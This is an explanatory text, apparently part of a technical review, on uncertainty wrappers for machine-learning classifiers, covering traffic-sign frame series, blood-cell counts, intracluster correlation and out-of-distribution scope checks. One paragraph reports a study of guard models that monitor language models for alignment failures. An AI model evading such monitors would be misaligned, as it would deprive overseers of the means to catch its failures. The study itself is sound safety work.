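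However, the grouping problem that probably distorted Gerber and colleagues' pedestrian study could affect this result too, because a neural network or an ensemble gives almost every picture its own value. The wrapper's lead would be more convincing if it held when all methods were compared in bins of equal size. A lead in reliability also doesn't show that the wrapper was better at separating easy pictures from hard ones.

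For sets of answers, combining the wrapper with conformal prediction gave the best adaptivity and conditional coverage. A method is adaptive if it returns small sets for easy inputs and larger ones for difficult inputs. This result is plausible because the wrapper adds information about the situation and conformal prediction turns uncertainty into sets. The combination would benefit a car that can act on several possible signs, but a car that needs a probability for a single answer would not need the conformal part.

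All four authors worked at Fraunhofer IESE, as did the 2021 study's two authors. Developers know best how to tune their own method, and they also choose the quality factors and the application. No independent group appears to have repeated either comparison. Who runs the tests can affect which method performs better on real data, but not the mathematical properties of the bounds.

### Other estimators outside the model

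Several other methods also leave the original model unchanged but use different information. *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) presents a wrapper that adds uncertainty to any black-box classifier using the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It can distinguish "70%, give or take 2 points" from "70%, but anything from 40 to 95% is possible". The system can then withhold decisions that are too uncertain. The experiments covered only binary classifiers, and the wrapper captured only aleatoric uncertainty. The Dirichlet wrapper doesn't count errors in groups of similar situations, so its estimates lack the binomial bound that an uncertainty wrapper computes for each leaf.

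In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) estimate uncertainty for networks that predict a number, such as a distance. They train an auxiliary model on the original inputs and the frozen network's outputs. They note that adding uncertainty estimates to a trained network usually requires access to its parameters or gradients, which a buyer may not have.

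Unlike a decision tree with nine named factors, an auxiliary model that sees the whole input might learn that estimates are worse when a parked van hides part of a pedestrian, even if no engineer thought of that factor. However, an expert can't easily check what the auxiliary model has learned, and it is itself a data-driven model that can fail on unfamiliar pictures.

Other researchers train a second model on the activations in a network's hidden layers. These activations may contain warning signs that don't appear in the output, such as weak support for an answer that still gets a high score. This approach requires access to the network's internals, so a carmaker can't use it on a detector bought without that access. Engineers must also retrain the second model whenever the supplier changes the network.

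All of these methods can provide a guarantee. As Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues explain, conformal prediction can correct any rough estimate of uncertainty, including one from a second neural network. Engineers could also calculate binomial bounds for bins of such estimates, as for the soft trees. An uncertainty wrapper therefore differs from these methods less in its guarantee than in the readable link between its estimate and the situation.

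*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) uses the word "wrapper" differently, for a method that processes the outputs of Bayesian networks or deep ensembles. It calculates a lower and an upper probability for each answer. For the five networks in the earlier example, these would be 0.60 and 0.95 for "speed limit 50", and the width of the interval reflects uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. On corrupted pictures, the credal wrapper estimated uncertainty better than the ensembles and Bayesian networks alone, but it required more computation.

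The interval is not a confidence bound on the error rate, since all five networks can be wrong together. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also criticizes the method for still depending on disagreement between networks with different random starting values. "Epistemic wrapping", a method from 2025, likewise processes the outputs of Bayesian networks. Neither method uses information from outside the model, such as rain sensor readings. *Epistemic Deep Learning* uses "wrapper" even more broadly, calling conformal prediction a wrapper method because it works on top of any model.

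### Could a wrapper work for a language model?

A language model produces softmax scores too, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the scores of the tokens in an answer gives the answer's probability, but this is a poor measure of whether the answer is true. Ten tokens with a score of 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 60%, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. A model can also word the same correct fact in many ways, which divides the probability among them.

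*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) tested up to 20 language models on seven sets of scientific questions and evaluated 685,000 long answers. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, pushed the token probabilities towards the extremes and made them less reliable as measures of uncertainty. Models with further training for reasoning showed the same effect, although the reasoning process appeared to reduce it in some cases. Training a model to be an assistant can therefore damage the scores that an in-model estimate uses.

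A user can also get a confidence value by asking the model how sure it is, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. In 2025, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* compared these two methods with the probability of the answer and with CoCoA, a hybrid method, on four question-answering tasks. CoCoA was the most reliable overall, and each measure captured a different aspect of the model's confidence. Software packages such as the one in *UQLM* (2025) now offer a range of these measures. Most of the measures use only the model's answers, so a model that repeats the same false statement ten times will look certain.

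A wrapper could add facts about the situation. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' warranty questions, and counts an answer as wrong if it promises a free repair that the contract does not cover. Quality factors could include the language of the question, the type of product, whether the system found the relevant contract clause, and how many of ten repeated answers agree. If one leaf of the tree contains 600 calibration questions and the model got 30 of them wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, and the same binomial formula used for traffic signs gives an upper bound of about 7.5% at 99% confidence.

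The target application scope is a bigger obstacle. The company can define which products, countries and languages its assistant covers and collect typical questions from customers. A general-purpose assistant gets questions about anything from tax law to poetry to broken software, and the mix changes constantly, so nobody can draw a representative calibration sample or say how likely a new question is to be in scope. A wrapper uses the worst-case uncertainty outside its scope, so its estimate would be close to 100% for many questions and therefore useless.

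Checking the answers is also harder. A traffic sign has one correct label, but a long answer may contain eight true statements and one false one. Engineers would have to decide whether the whole answer counts as wrong or calculate the uncertainty for each statement. They might need experts to label thousands of cases, and they would have to repeat the calibration for each new version of the model, because the existing bounds are based on the previous version's mistakes.

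Quality factors such as a question's subject, length and language may be less informative than rain or distance. Two questions can match on all three even though one rests on a false assumption that misleads the model. Checking whether the model's repeated answers agree would probably detect some of these cases, but much of the wrapper's information would then come from the model itself.

Nobody appears to have published a test of an uncertainty wrapper on a language model. A useful test would start with a narrow task like the warranty assistant and compare three estimates on the same questions: a hybrid measure such as CoCoA after calibration, a tree that uses only facts about the situation, and a tree that uses both. If the third did no better than the first, collecting facts about the situation would not be worth the effort.

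## What changes when inputs belong to one scene or one sample?

A car photographs the same traffic sign many times as it approaches, and a laboratory measures tens of thousands of cells from one blood sample. A basic wrapper estimates the uncertainty of each picture or cell separately. Combining the pictures can improve the answer. For example, if a classifier reads nine pictures of a sign as "50" and one as "80", the "80" is probably a mistake. But the pictures share the same sign, weather and lens, so their errors tend to occur together, which makes the uncertainty of the combined answer hard to calculate. For the same reason, a leaf with 1,000 similar pictures contains less evidence than a leaf with 1,000 independent ones.

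### Three simple rules

Suppose a wrapper gives three successive frames (single images from a camera sequence) uncertainties of 10%, 5% and 2% as the car gets closer to a sign. Groß and colleagues compare three ways of combining them:

- The *naive* rule multiplies them, which gives 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.
- The *opportune* rule takes the minimum, 2%.
- The *worst-case* rule takes the maximum, 10%.

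The product is the probability that all three frames are wrong if their errors are independent. Mud on the sign can make the errors dependent, because if it makes a "30" look like an "80" in the first frame, it will probably do so in the next two. In the extreme case, the third frame is wrong only when the first two are also wrong, so the probability of three errors is 2%, which is 200 times the product.

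Different networks still tend to fail on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on small standard images and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.60. If two networks each fail on 1% of images with that correlation, they fail together on 0.6%, while the product rule gives 0.01%. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more, but the errors were still not independent.

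Majority voting adds a second complication, because a vote among three frames can fail when only two of them are wrong. With uncertainties of 10%, 5% and 2% and independent errors, the probability of at least two errors is 0.78%. The product of the three uncertainties, which also assumes independence, is 0.01%, so it is 78 times too low for a voted answer.

The minimum and the maximum aren't safe limits for a vote either. In *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) study votes among prediction sets whose errors may depend on each other in any way. Their result also applies to single answers, which are sets with one member. For three voters with the same error rate, the vote can be wrong up to 1.5 times as often as each voter. Suppose each frame is wrong in 4% of series and the errors always come in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs failing together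 in 2% of series. The vote then fails in 6% of series, although the minimum and the maximum are both 4%. It would fail in 4% if all three frames always failed together, and in about 0.5% if they failed independently. Gasparin and Ramdas regard the worst case as unusual, but anyone making a safety argument would have to rule it out.

The minimum has two further weaknesses. Groß and colleagues point out that a leaf's bound is occasionally too low, and that a rule that picks the lowest of ten estimates is more likely to pick such a leaf. The lowest estimate may also belong to a frame whose prediction was outvoted. If the model predicts "80" for two distant, blurred frames and "50" for a close, sharp one with an uncertainty of 2%, the majority answer is "80". It would make no sense to report that answer with an uncertainty of 2%, because the 2% estimate is the best evidence that "80" is wrong.

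### A wrapper that uses earlier frames

Groß and colleagues avoid choosing a rule. Their time-series wrapper stores the classifier's outputs and the ordinary wrapper's uncertainties for one sign in a buffer, which it empties when a tracker reports a new sign. After each frame, a majority vote combines the classifier's outputs so far, with ties going to the most recent of the tied answers. A second decision tree then estimates how likely the voted answer is to be wrong, using the ordinary quality factors, such as rain, and four new ones calculated from the buffer.

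For example, suppose the classifier reads four frames as "80", "50", "50" and "50", with uncertainties of 21%, 21%, 3.4% and 3.4%. The voted answer is "50", and the four factors are:

- the *agreement ratio*, the share of frames that agree with the voted answer: 3/4
- the *length* of the series so far: 4
- the *number of distinct outputs*: 2
- the *cumulative certainty*, the sum of the certainties of the agreeing frames: 0.79 + 0.966 + 0.966, or about 2.72.

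To turn these values into an uncertainty, the engineers run the vote on calibration series and count how often the voted answer is wrong in each leaf, for example when three of four frames agree in heavy rain. If mud leads to the same wrong sign in ten frames, that series counts as ten errors in the leaf for full agreement. The second tree therefore needs no assumption about how the errors of successive frames depend on each other.

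The study used 1,307 series of 29 or 30 photographs from the German traffic-sign benchmark, with simulated weather and other image defects. Over runs of ten frames, a convolutional neural network misclassified 7.89% of single frames. The voted answer was wrong less often, 5.57% of the time on average and 3.69% after the tenth frame, without an extra sensor. Voting makes no difference in the first two frames, because if the first two answers differ, the vote uses the more recent one.

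These figures also show that errors within a series depend strongly on each other. If ten frames failed independently at an average rate of 7.89%, at least half of them would be wrong in less than 0.06% of series. The voted answer after ten frames was wrong more than 60 times as often. Part of the excess comes from weather, which makes some whole series harder, and an ordinary wrapper can measure that. But the product rule was still badly overconfident even though the uncertainties it multiplies already account for weather, so frames must also share causes of error that the quality factors miss.

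| Answer | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Latest frame only | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Vote | Product | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Minimum | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Vote | Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

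The first row's Brier score is not comparable with the others because voting changed the answers and made the task easier. For the voted answers, a constant estimate of 5.57% would score 0.0526, and the maximum did worse. The maximum was almost never overconfident, but so cautious that a car would gain little from the extra frames. The product's Brier score looks reasonable, but nearly all its unreliability is overconfidence. Groß and colleagues also compared the estimates with the observed error rates in ten groups, and the product was too low in almost all of them.

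The time-series wrapper scored 26% lower than the minimum, which was the best of the simple rules. The comparison somewhat favours the wrapper, since only it had a tree calibrated on voted answers. But recalibrating the minimum could remove at most its unreliability of 0.0015, which would leave its score at 0.0466. Most of the advantage must therefore come from the new factors, which separate easy cases from hard ones more sharply.

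Agreement between frames was the most useful information. The agreement ratio alone lowered the score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, and adding cumulative certainty lowered it to 0.0356, the same as using all four factors. Cumulative certainty alone lowered the score only to 0.0457, but combining it with the length lowered it to 0.0361. This makes sense because a total certainty of 2.7 is nearly perfect after three frames but poor after nine. Groß and colleagues caution that other datasets may favour other factors.

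The lowest uncertainty was 0.72%, guaranteed at 99.9% confidence, and it applied to 65.9% of cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest uncertainty was more than twice as high and applied to just over half as many cases.

Even so, 0.72% is a rate per frame, not per sign. Suppose 100 signs each have ten frames in the best leaf, and for five of those signs the voted answer is wrong in the first of these frames and right in the other nine. That is 5 errors in 1,000 frames, or 0.5%. But a car that acts as soon as the uncertainty drops below 1% will act wrongly on 5% of the signs. Engineers designing such a car should calibrate on the frame at which it would act, using series from the real tracker. The study took its series from the benchmark, so its bounds leave out errors that arise when a tracker merges two neighbouring signs into one series.

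### How much evidence is in ten similar frames?

The second tree deals with dependence between the frames of the sign ahead, but the calibration frames also come in series. The binomial bound treats each frame in a leaf as independent evidence. If the model always gets all ten frames in a series right or all ten wrong, nine of them add no evidence beyond the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intracluster correlation*, ρ. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, define it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups, and illustrate it with exam grades in seminar groups. If ρ is 0, belonging to the same group tells nothing about a student's grade. If ρ is 1, everyone in a group has the same grade. For groups of equal size *m*, the *design effect* is

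DE = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

and the *effective sample size* is the number of observations divided by DE.

For example, a leaf with 956 independent frames and no errors has a bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. If the frames instead come in series of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 956 frames then count as about 174 independent frames, and the bound rises to about 3.9%.

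| Correlation within a series | Effective number of frames | Upper bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 956 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 503 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 174 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 96 | 7.0% |

The correlations in this table are invented, and the leaf is different from the one behind Groß and colleagues' 0.72% bound. Their leaf probably held roughly 72,000 frames, with an error rate of about 0.63%. Dependence between frames affects its bound less, because the observed error rate makes up most of that bound. If the frames came in series of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each series, the bound would rise from 0.72% to about 0.9%.

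The calibration data have a second source of dependence, however, because the 28 weather versions of each original series resemble each other. On average, about 184 of the leaf's frames would come from each of the 392 originals. If those 184 frames had an average correlation of only 0.1, the bound would be about 1.1%. If each original series counted as a single case, an error rate of 0.63% would correspond to two or three errors in 392, and the bound would be about 3%.

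Groß and colleagues did not publish the correlation, so we can't tell where in this range the correct bound lies. Their test on 392 other series is somewhat reassuring, because the time-series wrapper's overconfidence was zero, meaning that the error rate stayed below the bound in every leaf. But a 99.9% confidence level means that the bound should fail for at most one in 1,000 draws of calibration data, and one successful test can't show that failures are that rare.

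Survey statisticians handle the same problem by putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula. *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little et al., 2014) tested this in simulations with groups of three. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the two-sided version of the wrapper's bound, mostly achieved at least its nominal coverage. Coverage sometimes fell below that level when the design effect had to be estimated from the sample, so the adjustment is a good approximation but does not guarantee coverage.

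The estimated design effect is also undefined when the sample contains no errors, as Franco and colleagues note, because a leaf without errors gives no information about whether errors cluster. Safety engineers would most like to use the estimate for these leaves, but they would have to use a correlation estimated from other leaves or from a pilot study. The cautious alternative is to assume a correlation of 1 and count series instead of frames.

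### Adding up uncertainties in a blood sample

Groups are far larger in the blood-cell study by Jöckel and colleagues, which used one blood sample from each of 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured cells per sample and 6.9 million in total. The researchers split the samples by donor, with 33 for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. Four small neural networks each predicted whether a cell belonged to one type: lymphocyte, B cell, T cell or natural killer cell.

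The density, cluster and percentile factors compare a cell with the rest of its sample. The wrapper recalculates them for every sample, so it can adapt to samples with generally weak or strong signals. But an unusual sample can distort the factors for thousands of cells at once.

Doctors look at the proportions of cell types to see whether a patient's immune system is disturbed, and rarely need to know the type of a single cell. Jöckel and colleagues therefore added up the cells' uncertainties to get a range for each proportion. The lower limit for the number of lymphocytes is the sum of the certainties of all cells the network classified as lymphocytes. The upper limit is the number of those cells plus the sum of the uncertainties of all other cells.

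Suppose the network classifies 20,000 of 65,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 1% each, and the other 45,000 as non-lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 0.4% each. The lower limit on the lymphocyte count is 20,000 × 0.99 = 19,800, and the upper limit is 20,000 + 45,000 × 0.004 = 20,180. Lymphocytes therefore make up between 30.5% and 31.0% of the sample.

For the three subtypes, two networks have to be right, one about the cell being a lymphocyte and one about the subtype. The lower limit adds up the products of the two certainties. This resembles the naive rule, but multiplying certainties close to 1 introduces little error, whereas multiplying small uncertainties can introduce a large one. For example, if the certainties are 95% and 98%, their product is 93.1%, and the true probability that both answers are right is between 93% and 95%, whatever the dependence.

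The published formula for the subtype range contains a small mistake, however. It divides both limits by the lowest possible number of lymphocytes, but the lower limit should be divided by the highest possible number. With at least 1,900 natural killer cells and between 19,800 and 20,180 lymphocytes, the formula gives a lower limit of 9.6%, although the true share could be 9.4%.

### Does the range cover the sample or only the average?

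The sum of the uncertainties is an upper bound on the *expected* number of errors, as long as each cell's uncertainty is at least its probability of error. This holds even if the cells' errors are dependent, because expected values add up either way. The actual number of errors in one patient's sample can be higher than this bound.

Suppose a network labels 1,000 cells in every sample as natural killer cells, and all of these labels are right in 99 samples out of 100 and wrong in the remaining one. An uncertainty of 1% per cell is then exactly correct. The lower limit on the count is 990 for every sample, which matches the average number of natural killer cells. But the one bad sample contains none, and its patient gets the same narrow range as everyone else.

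Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, make the same distinction between the share of drug-resistant viruses in a set of samples and the share in the population the samples came from. They argue that a method tested on finite samples should be judged on the share in those samples, and they calculate prediction intervals for it. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, found in simulations that the distinction made little practical difference. For most methods, ordinary confidence intervals also covered the actual share in the sample, even with only 50 items.

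Both studies assume that the items in a sample are independent. Under that assumption the blood ranges would be safe too. In the lymphocyte example, the expected errors are 200 cells wrongly accepted and 180 wrongly rejected, so the expected true count is 19,980. It lies 180 cells above the lower limit and 200 below the upper one. With independent errors, the actual count would typically differ from its expected value by about 19 cells, so it would almost never leave the range. (The margin exists only because errors in the two directions partly cancel out. If a network never rejected a true lymphocyte, the lower limit would be the expected count itself.)

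Even a very small correlation changes this because the groups are so large. With a correlation of 0.01 among the 20,000 accepted cells and among the 45,000 rejected ones, the typical deviation grows from 19 to about 350 cells, nearly twice the margin, so the range would often miss the true count. The summed uncertainties therefore bound the expected count, but they bound one patient's count only if the cells' errors are almost perfectly independent.

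Nor does the 99% confidence level fill the gap, because it refers to draws of calibration data and not to patients.

In the test, the ranges commonly included the true proportion and were clearly wider for samples in which the network's count was visibly off. A wide range is therefore a warning sign that the count may be off, and the uncertainties of the single cells then help to find the cause. In sample 28, for instance, two cell populations overlapped in the plots that laboratory staff use to sort cells. Sorting the cells again by hand would not have helped, so the laboratory would need new blood or different fluorescent markers to distinguish the cell types.

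In sample 18, the network misclassified part of a cluster of natural killer cells, and the wrapper marked only some of those cells as uncertain. The range was too narrow to include the true proportion. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that dependence between cells of the same sample may be the reason, and that the chosen confidence level may have contributed. They add that obtaining independent cells would require an unrealistic number of blood samples.

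One simple explanation is the small number of donors. If one person in 50 has blood that confuses the network in a particular way, there is a 51% chance that none of the 33 calibration donors is such a person. Measuring more cells from the same donors would not help. With a correlation of 0.01 between cells from the same donor, the 2.3 million calibration cells provide about as much information as 3,300 independent cells, and adding more cells could not raise this above 33/0.01 = 3,300. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a study of patients grouped by medical practice, describes the extreme case in which all members of a group are identical and there is no point in measuring more than one.

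Counting donors instead of cells reflects the evidence more accurately. If sample 18 were the only one of the 34 test samples whose range missed the true proportion of natural killer cells, the binomial formula would give an upper bound of about 18%, at 99% confidence, on the share of donors whose range misses the true proportion.

### Calibrating on whole series and samples

The most direct remedy is to treat each series or donor as one unit of evidence. For traffic signs, engineers can pick one frame at random from each calibration series and calculate the bounds from those frames alone. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, use this kind of subsampling for conformal prediction, for example with several measurements per patient. A single random pick discards most of the data and makes the result depend on which observations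 are picked, so they recommend repeating the pick many times and combining the results. For the data of Groß and colleagues, engineers should pick one frame per original series, not one per weather version.

Labelling fewer frames from each of more series also helps. If frames within a series have a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 frames count as about 1,800 independent frames when they come from 1,000 series (ten from each), and about 6,700 when they come from 5,000 series (two from each). Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken less than a metre apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. These distances are a rule of thumb rather than measurements, but engineers can use them as a starting point for choosing which frames of a drive to label.

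For blood samples, a laboratory could calibrate the range itself. It would take 33 new donors, find the factor by which each donor's range would have to grow to include the true proportion, and widen every later patient's range by the largest of these factors. If the patients come from the same population as the donors, the widened range includes the true proportion with a probability of at least 33/34, or 97%, however strongly the cells within a sample depend on each other. This probability is an average over draws of donors. The range might become much wider for everyone, since a single sample like number 18 would determine the factor.

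Conformal prediction also has versions for grouped data. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume only that groups are exchangeable with each other and that observations are exchangeable within each group. This is weaker than the usual assumption that all individual observations are exchangeable. Their method gives every group the same total weight, so a series with 30 frames counts no more than one with 10. For 99% coverage, it needs at least 99 calibration groups, and with fewer its prediction sets include every possible answer. The 392 original series would be enough, but the 33 donors would not.

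This method covers only the first observation from a new group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends it to new groups that already have a few labelled observations. The extended method uses about half of these observations to adjust the prediction to the group and the rest for calibration. Because the new group is still incomplete, the method assigns it the size of a randomly chosen earlier group and leaves that earlier group out of the calibration. For example, a laboratory technician could sort a few hundred cells of a new blood sample by hand, and the method could use them to detect that the patient's blood is unusual. The technician would have to choose those cells at random, because the guarantee assumes that they are typical of the rest of the sample.

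## What happens when operation differs from the calibration data?

A wrapper's bounds are based on the mistakes that a classifier made on the calibration data. For a classifier used in a car, engineers collect those data on particular streets in particular years, but the car later drives on other streets. Some differences don't affect whether the bounds hold, while others make the bounds far too low without any sign of this in the wrapper's output.

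### Three kinds of change

The mildest change is in how often known situations occur. In the invented tree for traffic signs, nearby signs have an uncertainty of 0.6% in dry weather and 3.4% in rain. The average is about 0.9% if 10% of the pictures show rain, and rises to 1.7% in a wet autumn when 40% do. The estimates in both leaves are still correct, because the classifier is no worse in rain than before. The car just gets the higher estimate more often. This holds only if the rain itself stays the same. The wet leaf covers everything above 2 mm per hour, so its error rate will change if downpours replace drizzle.

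A change in the mix of cases inside a leaf is more dangerous. The leaf in the earlier example contained 90% fully visible pedestrians (0.1% failures) and 10% pedestrians behind parked vans (20% failures), which gave a true error rate of 2.1% and a bound of 2.6%. If the car moves to a district where half of the pedestrians are behind vans, the true rate rises to about 10%. The wrapper still outputs 2.6% because rain, distance and its other factors have not changed.

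The component can also operate outside its target application scope. The leaf's error rate then no longer applies, and the estimate depends on the scope compliance model. If that model fails to detect this and leaves the scope probability at 0.99, a foreign sign that reaches the 0.6% leaf gets an uncertainty of 1.6%.

Concept drift, in which the correct answer to an input changes over time, is the hardest case to notice. If the authorities give an existing sign a new meaning, pictures of it look the same as before and only the correct answer changes, so nobody can detect the drift by examining the inputs. Kläs considers such drift unavoidable in the long run in any complex setting that is not governed purely by stable physical laws.

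### Ways to check the scope

The simplest scope check compares measurements with fixed boundaries. Kläs gives the example of a scope that covers all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A car can check the country, date and vehicle type with simple rules, which engineers can verify and certify.

Such rules cover only what the system measures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues studied a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). Their written scope required a certain approach path and clear daylight without fog or rain. The dataset contained the aircraft's position and angles but no weather, so their monitor could check only the path. When they added artificial fog, blur or noise to the images, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor could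 not detect the change. The path check still helped during development by showing that only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within the intended approach path.

Another approach is to compare each input with the development data. For every training image, Dario and colleagues calculated brightness, saturation, the amount of edge detail and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). Their monitor flags a new image if any of the four values is extreme compared with the training images. This can catch heavy fog, which washes out edges, but is unlikely to catch a foreign sign photographed in ordinary light. It also raises false alarms. If each of the four checks flags 1% of ordinary images, together they flag up to 4%.

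Out-of-distribution detectors also try to recognise unfamiliar content. Most flag an input if the classifier's scores are low or if the values in its hidden layers are far from those for the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither signal shows whether an input comes from a different source. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two produced similar values in the network's hidden layers. A common distance-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

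SafeML, a method that researchers at Fraunhofer IESE helped to develop, compares batches of inputs with the training data. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, plots the share of inputs below each value of a feature for both datasets and finds the largest gap between the two curves. It needs a batch because a single input has no distribution. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated that 91 inputs are enough for a model that classifies driving styles in a simulator, and raised the number to 120 for safety. That is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres. One strange sign among 120 ordinary frames would also hardly change the distance.

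A statistical distance can also increase because of harmless changes. Data from an hour of steady rain differs greatly from a training set with mixed weather, even if the wrapper has a well-calibrated leaf for rain. Engineers therefore have to choose a threshold for the distance, and *Q-SafeML*, a 2025 extension of the method to quantum machine learning, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

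### Why a detector's score is not a probability

The wrapper needs the probability that an input is in scope, but a detector produces a score or an alarm. Converting that output into a probability requires knowing how common out-of-scope inputs are.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 40% of out-of-scope inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. If one input in 1,000 is out of scope, an input that triggers the alarm has only a 0.8% chance of being out of scope, because nearly all alarms come from ordinary inputs. If one input in ten is out of scope, that chance is 47%. Testing the detector cannot show how common out-of-scope inputs will be on a future drive, so it cannot show which figure will apply.

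The conversion also depends on what the out-of-scope inputs look like. Li and colleagues show this for generative models, which estimate how likely an input is under the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is out of scope depends on how that likelihood compares with the input's likelihood under the distribution of out-of-scope inputs. A model of the training data does not estimate the second likelihood.

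Farhad and colleagues (2023) fitted a curve that converts SafeML's distance for a batch of inputs into an estimated error rate between 0 and 1. To fit it, they corrupted pictures of traffic signs with artificial fog and frost and formed batches of 50 with steadily rising error rates. They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and rejected batches with an estimate above 0.5. When the test pictures had the same two corruptions, the method correctly rejected 11 batches and missed one bad batch. With frost and snow, it rejected 14, half wrongly, and missed three. With two kinds of blur, it rejected 13, five wrongly, and missed none. The curve is therefore less accurate for corruptions that its designers did not anticipate.

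Using this number as the wrapper's scope uncertainty also counts mistakes twice, because it estimates the error rate and not the probability of being out of scope. Suppose the classifier fails on 20% of pictures in heavy German rain. The leaf for heavy rain already includes that 20%. If the scope estimate is also 20%, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, which is cautious but far above the actual error rate of 20%.

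A wrapper should measure distance from its calibration data, which represent its intended scope, and not from the detector's training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates the method on a traffic-sign classifier. Ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00, while real traffic signs scored at most 0.11. This was an easy test because house numbers are not traffic signs. A second demonstration used a YOLO model trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Street scenes from Cityscapes, mostly from German cities, were treated as out of scope and scored about 0.44. Gerber and colleagues put their wrapper around a YOLO detector with the same kind of training, but German streets were its intended scope. If the wrapper used 0.44 as its scope uncertainty, its estimates there could never fall below 44%.

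### How well do detectors predict errors?

Recent evidence suggests that out-of-distribution detectors are unreliable on their own. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with detectors based on the classifiers' scores, setting each threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed. On average, more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images also passed. Larger models did better but did not solve the problem. Deep ensembles have a particular weakness, because with more training data their members agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs.

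These figures concern unfamiliar inputs, which do not always lead to errors. Dario and colleagues accept an earlier finding that out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's mistakes, because models handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. Researchers also use out-of-distribution scores to predict mistakes directly. But according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), evaluations mostly treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a deployed system receives both.

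SafeML can recognise a batch full of unknown traffic signs, but there is little evidence that it detects ordinary mistakes on known ones. In the 2022 study by Farhad and colleagues, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. For traffic signs, a suitable threshold separated the two groups completely. However, the researchers had left one type of sign out of the training data, and most of the mistakes were pictures of that sign. In the driving simulator, too, a batch counted as bad only if the model got all 120 frames wrong, and the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

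Detectors seem more useful as an addition to other information. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which check the behaviour of a language model. Adding two out-of-distribution detectors raised the average failure detection rate by 7 percentage points. Combining several guard models helped little because their outputs were highly correlated. Language models are very different from traffic sign recognition, but the result fits the idea behind wrappers that adding a new source of information helps more than duplicating an existing one.

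Engineers could apply this by giving the detector's score to the wrapper's tree as a quality factor. If the calibration data contain enough in-scope pictures with unusual scores, the tree can put them in a separate leaf, and the binomial bound then gives an error rate for pictures with those scores. Engineers don't have to guess how common out-of-scope inputs are, but the bound covers only the kinds of unusual picture in the calibration data.

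### Wrong measurements

A wrapper can also fail because its sensors fail. Suppose 30% of pictures show rain, and the classifier fails on 1% of dry pictures and 10% of wet ones. Engineers who calibrate in a simulator, as Gerber and colleagues did, know the true weather, so they would measure these rates. But if a rain sensor on the road misses a quarter of the wet pictures, those pictures reach the dry leaf and raise its error rate to 1.9%, almost twice what the engineers measured.

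Calibrating with the sensor's readings would have put the 1.9% in the leaf from the start. The estimate would be less sharp but correct for as long as the sensor kept making mistakes at the same rate. If the sensor later got stuck on "dry", every picture would reach the dry leaf, and the error rate there would be 3.7%.

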